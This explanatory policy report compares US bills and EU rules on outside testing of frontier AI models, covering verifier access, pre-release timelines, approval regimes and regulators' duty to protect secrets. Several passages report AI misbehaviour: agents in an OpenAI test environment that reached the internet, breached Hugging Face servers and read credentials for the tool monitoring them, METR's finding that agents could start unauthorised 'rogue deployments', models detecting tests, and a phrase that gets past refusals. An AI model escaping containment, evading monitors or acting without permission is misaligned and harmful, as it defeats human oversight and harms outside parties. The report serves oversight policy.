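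Bullock's larger objection concerned state law. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He thought it reasonable to replace state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones, but expected courts to read the phrase as covering more than those rules. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

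### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge and divides developers into three groups:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or begun to. They must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
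- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a licensed verification organization to assess them continuously.

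FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less. A well-funded start-up with no product could therefore have trained one of the world's largest models without any of these duties. The July bill removed the revenue condition for the first group.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, much as an Illinois auditor would. The verification organization decides whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A company that followed a poor framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the verification organization's assessment.

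A model is "good enough" for the assessment if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Verifiers might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly epidemic. Technical skill can help them estimate both, but it cannot determine how much risk the public should accept.

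### What a verification organization could examine

The FRONTIER Act would give verification organizations a statutory right of access. A very large developer would have to provide prompt access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information that the assessment reasonably requires. The verification organization would not need evidence of wrongdoing, and its work would cover models that the company uses only internally. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding or after an incident.

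"Systems" is broader than the Illinois law's "materials", and the most natural reading includes the model. But the access clause does not mention weights, fine-tuning or reduced-safeguard versions, so a developer could offer ordinary API access and argue that nothing more was reasonably necessary. The Commerce Department could largely prevent this argument in its minimum requirements for assessments. The verifier's report must also describe any material limit on its access, so officials would at least know what the verifier had not seen.

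A developer may impose secrecy rules on the verifier only if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect confidential business information. The yearly auditor is in a weaker position, because the same bill expressly allows a developer to restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. To get a licence, a verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also follow rules on disclosing its funding and avoiding conflicts of interest.

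If a very large developer does not let its verifier test a model version that does not refuse requests, the verifier cannot sue, but it can refer the case to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have joined the scheme. If a court agrees that the test was reasonably necessary, it can fine the developer up to $1 million for each day it withholds access. Over a year, the fine could reach $365 million, about 1.8% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum is higher, at 3% of revenue, but the US Attorney General could also ask the court to order the company to give access.

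The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The public gets a redacted copy, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand the full report and the evidence behind it.

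If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

### How soon the access rights would begin

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would take effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for granting the first licence. Very large developers would get another year after the department licenses an organization able to take on the work.

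If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August. If the department issued the first licence in December 2027, developers would have until December 2028 to hire a verifier, whose first report might not arrive until mid-2029. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also became law on 1 March 2027, its programme would have to exist by 30 May. The programme might not have enough skilled testers by then, but the department could at least begin requesting weights.

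The July bill would override state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it does not override stronger state laws. The revised bill still relies on verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards, Hashim and colleagues report. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

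### Warner's safety board and Schiff's licences

A bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner proposed a safety board that would get access to a model at least 45 days before its release, compared with a voluntary maximum of 30 days under the executive order. A planned release would be enough to trigger access, without an incident or suspicion. Opponents blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 29 September, the day Trump published the White House accord.

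In September, Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, argued for independent monitors who would have a more permanent presence inside AI companies and could evaluate and report risks (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He thought legislation was necessary to make every company accept them.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with verification organizations evaluating the models. A developer that refused access presumably could not get approval, because approval would require the evaluation. The same is true of car makers under EU law. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

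### Government testers inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a draft in early December. The evaluators would test models against government standards before a company released them or used them internally.

Testing models before companies use them internally would close the gap that the EU Code of Practice leaves for models that are never released. One reason to require such testing is the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test environment.

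Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills published or revised around the start of December. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gained new abilities, and require a certain level of human oversight. Resident testers would be well placed to check whether a company respected such limits, since the relevant evidence would be in its training plans and internal experiments.

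*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties for violations and describes the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress enacted the bill in March 2027, testers might not arrive until September 2028, several generations of models later.

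| Bill or draft | Who examines models | When | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Department of Energy | On request | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Unaffected |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private organisations | Regularly, after training | None | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | At least every six months (July version) | Emergency orders | July version overrides frontier laws; revised version keeps stronger ones |
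| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations | Before release | Release needs approval | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Commerce Secretary can block release | Keeps stronger laws |

Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. It combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

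### OpenAI's support for mandatory testing

OpenAI has supported both government testing and private audits. In June it proposed requiring developers to have CAISI evaluate their models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, pointed out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The effect of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. If it had enough staff for only two evaluations at a time and four companies submitted models in the same week, it might miss some deadlines, and those models could be released before their evaluations were finished.

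In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party audits. But OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, and its support for audits does not show that it would accept an emergency order to stop using a model internally.

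### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would also require independent evaluators to examine companies and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft sets no licensing requirements or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. It would not let the Commerce Department set such standards later. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, objected that a law overriding many state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

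The draft also makes it harder to act on an evaluator's findings. An evaluator would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to report an imminent danger. To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

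The danger must also be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. These figures are close to the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary makes the decision, and can issue an emergency order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, without first persuading a judge.

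After the Commerce Department acted against its models in June, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because a court would offer real protection against similar treatment. But the draft gives every developer the same protection, including one that has released something far more dangerous than Fable 5, and a detailed court case could take longer than an emergency allows.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic defending the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it. He made no equally firm promise about licensing evaluators or going to court, but suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

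Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. Lawmakers could adopt these provisions without accepting the rest of the draft.

### The case for private auditors

Supporters of private auditors argue that the auditors have more expertise and capacity than the government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the FRONTIER Act uses competing specialists, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only in an emergency. Auditors can also hire specialist subcontractors. A cybersecurity firm could bring in biologists for a single assessment, which is harder for an agency with fixed posts and slow recruitment.

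Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the model of independent verification, also backs the bill. It says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. This makes its endorsement more credible, but it does not show that the organisations doing the assessments would be equally independent.

Bullock's main concern is that developers choose and pay their auditors. He expects that under a law like Illinois's, auditors would compete to cause their clients the least trouble. An auditor that asks for a model's weights and three months of testing may lose business to one that asks only for documents and a week. The better auditors might then leave the market. He thinks licensing and detailed federal rules could prevent this.

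The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

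However, the bill shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms might take work that could bankrupt them without some protection, but the bill gives so much that a careless verifier risks little more than its licence.

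A simpler protection would be to have the regulator assign each developer a verifier and collect the fee. Verifiers could still compete on quality, but a developer could not punish a strict one by hiring someone else.

### The case for government testers

Government testers do not depend on developers for their income. They can also use classified information about how attackers work, which matters when testing whether a model can help with weapons. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for such tests. Testers based permanently at a company could follow a model's development over months instead of first examining it shortly before release.

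Bullock argues that the federal government needs to build technical expertise before a crisis, because it cannot build it in days once a crisis begins. Running its own tests would build that expertise faster than reading private auditors' reports.

But government testers can come under political pressure. Bullock noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally seemed sceptical about AI safety concerns. A tester's findings have little effect if the official who can act on them is not interested. Private verifiers would face the same problem under the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary appoints the official who licenses them and alone decides whether to issue an emergency order.

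Testers who work inside a company can also lose their independence. They may come to share its employees' assumptions, or hope for a better-paid job there. Rotating testers between companies and limiting where they can work afterwards would reduce this risk, but the limits could make it harder to recruit people with rare skills.

Neither private auditors nor government testers have an obvious advantage on speed. Private firms can probably recruit staff faster, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives developers so long to hire these firms that SAFE's government testers could start first.

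In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before internal and external use, and freedom for states to go further. Safety groups have not made the choice between public and private testers their main demand. A licensed private auditor could satisfy the demand for independence if it had full access and applied government standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers propose their own methods and benchmarks, which the Under Secretary approves or rejects as part of the licence.

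### Where the bills stand after the November elections

No bill described here had become law by early December 2026. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act took over its main AI safety provisions. Warner's bill had failed to pass the Senate. Schiff had just introduced the MONITOR Act, and SAFE was still a draft, with its sponsors seeking comments.

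Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. The change of control should help proposals that keep state laws in place, since many Democrats opposed the provision in the Great American AI Act that would override them. None of the three newest versions would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

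It also removes an obstacle in the Senate, where a Democrat will replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz, a Texas Republican, has favoured lighter regulation. In 2025 he championed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. He and other Republicans can still use the Senate's procedures to delay a bill.

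SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, while Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act. Republican support matters because any bill needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

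## Testing before release or inspection afterwards

Several of the bills in Congress would have outsiders test a model during a pre-release window, a fixed period before the public can use it. The European Commission can examine a model only after it has reached the market. This post-market power has no end date, but by the time it begins, people may already be using the model to do harm.

### One model on four calendars

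Suppose a developer plans to release a model with two serious flaws. Competent testers would discover in a week that a certain phrase gets past the model's refusals. They would need five weeks to discover that several copies working together can break into hospital networks, because they would first have to build a new test.

The executive order's voluntary 30-day period would begin on 3 April, and the 45-day period in Senator Warner's bill would begin on 19 March. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, and that period would begin on 5 April.

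Suppose researchers publish worrying results on 17 May. The European Commission spends three weeks consulting the AI Board and drafting its decision, then gives the developer three weeks to provide access. These periods are guesses, because the Commission sets a separate deadline in each decision.

| Route | Tests begin | Simple flaw found | Hard flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 3 April | 10 April | 8 May, 5 days after release |
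| Warner's bill | 19 March | 26 March | 23 April, 10 days before release |
| EU Code | 5 April | 12 April | 10 May, 7 days after release |
| Commission evaluation | 28 June | 5 July, 63 days after release | 2 August, 91 days after release |

Only the 45-day window is long enough to reveal both flaws before release. The developer would then have ten days to repair the second flaw, and might have to postpone the launch if that wasn't enough. All three windows are too short to reveal a flaw that takes eight weeks to find.

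The table slightly understates the executive order's effectiveness, because the order's 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model. If the public had to wait another 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, testers who kept their access would find the hard flaw eight days before the public launch. Under the Code, testers could continue after 3 May if the developer included them in its free access for evaluators. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also commits signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if that is necessary to keep its risks acceptable.

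If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter or shut the model down on any of these dates. Finding the hard flaw in August would still protect future victims, but attackers would have had three months to use it.

If the developer publishes the weights on 3 May, websites can later remove the file to slow its spread, and hospitals can repair their networks, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it. For such a model, finding the flaw ten days before release is far more useful than finding it five days afterwards.

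### How long testers need and how long they get

Charnock and colleagues found that testers given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests and try familiar ways around the safeguards, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. According to AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, evaluating a substantially new system often requires at least 20 business days.

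Testers have often had much less. The examples below are from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on evaluators' reports and developers' own documents. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
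| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release. Three working days would not have been enough to find even the simple flaw in the imagined model. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

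The list includes only tests whose length someone disclosed, so it may not represent the whole industry, but it shows that short tests remained common after the Code appeared in July 2025. Testers may also get no time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a new model to AISI.

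With a longer window for testing before release, testers may examine a different version from the one customers get, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release. Testers could repeat their most important tests on the final version, which would take less time than starting again. For GPT-5, METR also assessed whether incremental further development could create new risks, so its conclusions did not depend entirely on the model staying the same.

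### What one check before release misses

Even a thorough test shows only what a model was like when it was tested. Developers continue to train models after release. They also connect them to new tools and let them compute for longer before answering, both of which can make a model more capable without changing its weights. A model that could only describe a cyberattack in May might be able to carry one out in September if someone has built software that lets it run programs and correct its own mistakes.

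Testing methods improve, so a test in May might miss an ability that a better prompt or a new kind of fine-tuning brings out in October. Tests of a single model can also miss what happens when many copies interact. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said the number of agents in a group can change how they behave.

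Under the European Commission's text of the Code, a signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. These rules keep the assessment current but rely on the developer to notice important changes.

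### Models that never leave the company

A developer's plan to launch a model triggers the pre-release testing period, and post-market inspection powers begin after the launch. Neither covers a model that a company only uses internally.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the timing of testing matters. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities at the time and had disabled some safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI, a highly capable research model that it used only internally was responsible for much of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

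OpenAI had warnings before the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from their closed test environment in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

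METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the day before that alert. METR tested what the model could do, and even an excellent test of that kind might not reveal a weakness in the network where OpenAI ran its own experiments. An inspector would have needed access to the company's security records and test environment to find that weakness.

The European Commission might have struggled to examine the internal model even after the attack, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission could more easily justify examining GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, and could ask about the attack as part of that work. But a company that had released none of the models involved could argue that the Commission had no model to evaluate.

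OpenAI found that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Weaker protection inside companies may be common. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before using that version for anything except safety testing. The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The delay would give testers time before the company began using the model to write code or help with research. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened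 during testing.

Another option is to examine the company at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release. METR did this between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly resistant to being shut down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

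The exercise relied on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its main assessment. A statutory right of access could prevent companies from withdrawing and reduce the pressure on testers to stay on good terms with them.

### The case for approval before release

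A testing period before release gives outsiders time to examine a model, but does not necessarily let anyone stop its launch. Under an approval system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator or licensed auditor had judged it safe enough.

Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, that the most powerful AI models should be checked before release. The United States already checks medicines, cars and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and Sexton argues that these models could also cause catastrophic harm.

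The comparison with medicines is strongest when it concerns who must provide the evidence. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, so regulators do not have to wait for patients to be hurt before acting. Needing approval would similarly give an AI developer a reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly.

Medicines are easier to test than AI models, though. A drug trial measures particular effects in patients with a particular condition, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A model can also gain new abilities when someone connects it to a different tool, and it may detect signs that it is being tested. An approved model would therefore need more checks after release than the comparison with medicines might suggest.

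Sexton also argues that approval would be fairer than current US practice. The government stopped access to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon reported a way past its safeguards, but took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. The evidence cited for that similarity compares the two models' coding, which is a poor measure of how dangerous either was. But approval would still be fairer even if the government was right to treat the models differently, because a published standard would have let outsiders check its reasons.

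OpenAI halted the release of another model in September 2026 over safety concerns, so companies sometimes stop without being legally required to. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's collection, but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

### The case against approval before release

Requiring approval before release would delay access to useful models, which was OpenAI's complaint about the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Sexton acknowledges that developers release new models every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A model that could find a weakness in hospital software cannot help hospitals until it is approved, and attackers may find the weakness first.

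Giving defenders early access, as Sexton proposes, would reduce the harm from delaying a release. Testing can also overlap with the developer's own preparations, so a 45-day test need not delay a launch by the full 45 days. A firm deadline for the regulator would help, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would allow the release of dangerous models that an understaffed regulator had not finished testing, while automatic refusal would block developers' releases because the regulator was slow.

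Weak tests may also give false assurance. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A regulator that had to approve or reject a model based on such a result could approve a dangerous one, and customers might then take fewer precautions because the government had called it safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of outside evaluation and the independence of the evaluators.

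Sexton replies that approval is an assessment, not a scientific fact, and that decisions should be temporary and reversible where possible. A regulator could also publish what it tested and what it could not establish. Some customers would still trust the approval too much. But without an outside check, the developer would decide alone, often using the same imperfect tests, so weak science is a better reason for regulators to make modest claims than for having no outside check.

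Requiring approval could favour large companies. If preparing an application cost $2 million, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and 10% for one earning $20 million. Large companies might also help write rules that suit their methods, and Barez warned of companies "capturing regulation for their benefit". Governments could pay for tests of small developers' models, or require approval only for the most capable models. Exempting every small company would be riskier because it would repeat the Great American AI Act's loophole for well-funded start-ups.

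Some opponents fear that foreign rivals would overtake companies that have to wait for approval. Sexton's system would apply to any company releasing a frontier model in the United States, so a Chinese developer would face the same delay there as an American one. But the developer could still release the model's weights elsewhere, and Americans could download them, so requiring approval in one country does little to control models released abroad.

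Sexton concedes that a future administration could block a company's models for political reasons. Licensed private auditors might make this harder, as long as they did not depend on developers.

### How to combine the two

Lawmakers can combine the two designs. The European Commission's text of the Code already includes both outside tests before release and free access for evaluators afterwards. It also suggests staged release, in which a developer starts with approved users and delays publishing the weights. But signing the Code is voluntary, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

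A binding version could work as follows for the imagined model:

1. Outside testers receive the model on 19 March and discover both flaws by 23 April. The developer repairs them, and the testers check the final version.
2. On 3 May, hospitals and other defenders get access through the developer's servers. The public gets access two weeks later if no serious problem appears.
3. The developer waits several more months before publishing the weights.
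4. In September, it adds a tool that lets the model control other computers. Testers examine the abilities that the tool could affect before customers receive it.
5. The regulator can examine the model again at any time if researchers or an accident reveal something the earlier tests missed.

Regular inspections of the company would cover models that it never releases. They would have to include its test environments, where the Hugging Face attack began.

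Testing models before release would require far more staff than regulators have now. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at only $15 million a year. With limited staff, a regulator could rely on the developer's own tests for minor updates and reserve its longest examinations for models that are much more capable than their predecessors or whose weights the developer plans to publish.

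## How regulators must protect what they are shown

Longer tests and regular inspections would leave regulators holding more company secrets. Regulators would have a duty of confidentiality, which means not disclosing a secret to anyone who should not have it, and a separate duty of security, which means preventing others from stealing it. An official who emails a developer's training methods to a competitor breaches confidentiality. Storing the same file on a poorly protected server is a failure of security, because hackers can take it even if the official never tells anyone about it.

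### Two regulators that hackers robbed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, runs EDGAR, the system through which companies file their financial results. Companies can send a test file first to check that EDGAR will process it. According to the SEC (2019), some chose to put real, unpublished earnings in their test files.

In 2016 hackers copied thousands of these files to a server in Lithuania, according to the charges described in *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). On 19 May, the hackers took one company's test file six minutes after it reached EDGAR at 3:32 pm. Between 3:42 and 3:59 an associate bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings, and over the next day the associate sold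 the shares for a profit of more than $270,000. The SEC alleged that traders used stolen files before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but discovered the possible illegal trading only in August 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The agency told the public the following month. Commissioner Piwowar wrote in *Statement on Cybersecurity* (2017) that he had only just learned of the intrusion. The SEC charged nine defendants in January 2019 and settled with two of them in April 2020, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

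In 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, and took documents about the COVID-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval. The companies said that nobody had breached their own systems, according to Kemp and Hennop (2020), in *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency*. The EMA traced the breach to a single computer application and informed the companies whose documents the hackers had opened.

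In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online, together with internal emails about the agency's vaccine assessments. The EMA found that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined messages from different users and added titles in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Police opened a criminal investigation. The theft did not delay the agency's work on the vaccines.

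Officials at both agencies already had a legal duty to keep companies' secrets, but that could not stop outsiders from breaking in. Collecting less information would have helped the SEC, which did not need real earnings to test a filing system, but it would have done little for the EMA, which needed the manufacturer's data to assess a vaccine.

### What EU law requires of regulators

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

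Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that "strictly necessary" sets too high a threshold for regulators, since the Act does not define the phrase. The post treats it as a limit on disclosure, but in Article 78 it limits what authorities may request. The concern is still reasonable, because a developer could refuse to provide its weights by arguing that the regulator could answer the same question through an API.

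CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, used Article 78 to argue that the Commission should examine models only as a last resort. The Commission did not include this limit in its final Implementing Regulation, which requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". But the Regulation cannot override the Act, so a developer could still rely on the Act's stricter wording in court.

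Article 78 sets no standard for "adequate" cybersecurity. Measures that keep out an ordinary criminal may fail against a foreign intelligence service, which would have good reason to want a leading model. The article also lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Sharing can prevent two regulators from repeating the same work, but it also gives hackers another place to steal the information from.

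Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) also personally binds officials and committee members not to disclose professional secrets, even after they leave their posts. A Commission official who later joins an AI company is therefore barred from telling it how a rival trains its models.

### Secrecy rules for outside experts

The Implementing Regulation extends Article 339 to experts whom the Commission appoints to examine a model, because they are not ordinary officials. They must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment. Article 78's rules on cybersecurity and deletion also apply to them.

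Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must assess whether the person has suitable security procedures or can use someone else's. CCIA Europe wanted adequate security to be a strict condition of appointment. The final text does not expressly require the Commission to reject an expert with poor security, although the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect confidential information.

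CCIA Europe also objected that one expert could examine several competing companies and accidentally pass on a trade secret. The Regulation does not forbid using the same expert for competitors. A ban would reduce the risk, but it would also stop the Commission from reusing the few people with the necessary skills.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets tighter limits for the scientific panel. At least a third of the panel's members must support a request for a developer's information. Only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may then see what the developer sends, for a limited time and through a secure system. They must first explain how they will protect the information, and the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

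These limits make a leak less likely but may also make the panel's decisions less informed. If the panel considered sending an alert based partly on a developer's confidential test results, at least 28 of the 31 members whose votes it needs would not have seen those results.

### What an accused developer may see

A developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include another company's secrets. Suppose a start-up complains that a developer's model is unsafe and sends the Commission its own source code to show how the model failed. The developer needs to see the code to check the claim, but the start-up does not want a much larger company to read it.

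Articles 8 and 9 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 protect secrets through what EU competition lawyers call a "data room". After the European Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer may ask for the file. Its own staff receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with the secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full documents, electronically or at the Commission's premises. They must not tell the developer what the removed parts contain.

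In the example, the developer's outside expert could run the start-up's code and tell the developer that the code had caused the failure, but could not show it the relevant lines to explain the fault. If the developer needed more detail to defend itself, its outside advisers would have one week to ask for a version that it could read. An adviser who takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

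The Commission can withhold a document even from outside advisers in exceptional cases, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh its value to the defence. It can also decide to disclose a supposed secret. The company that supplied it then has one week to object, and if it does, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing it. CCIA Europe had complained that one week was too short for a case with many disputed documents, but the final text kept the deadline.

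The data room protects a complainant's code better than its identity. Uuk warned that a developer might cut off a customer for complaining about its model, and recommended keeping complainants' names confidential by default. The final Regulation does not expressly provide for such confidentiality.

### How US law protects company secrets

The main US secrecy law, the Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code), makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets learned through their work unless the law authorises it. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

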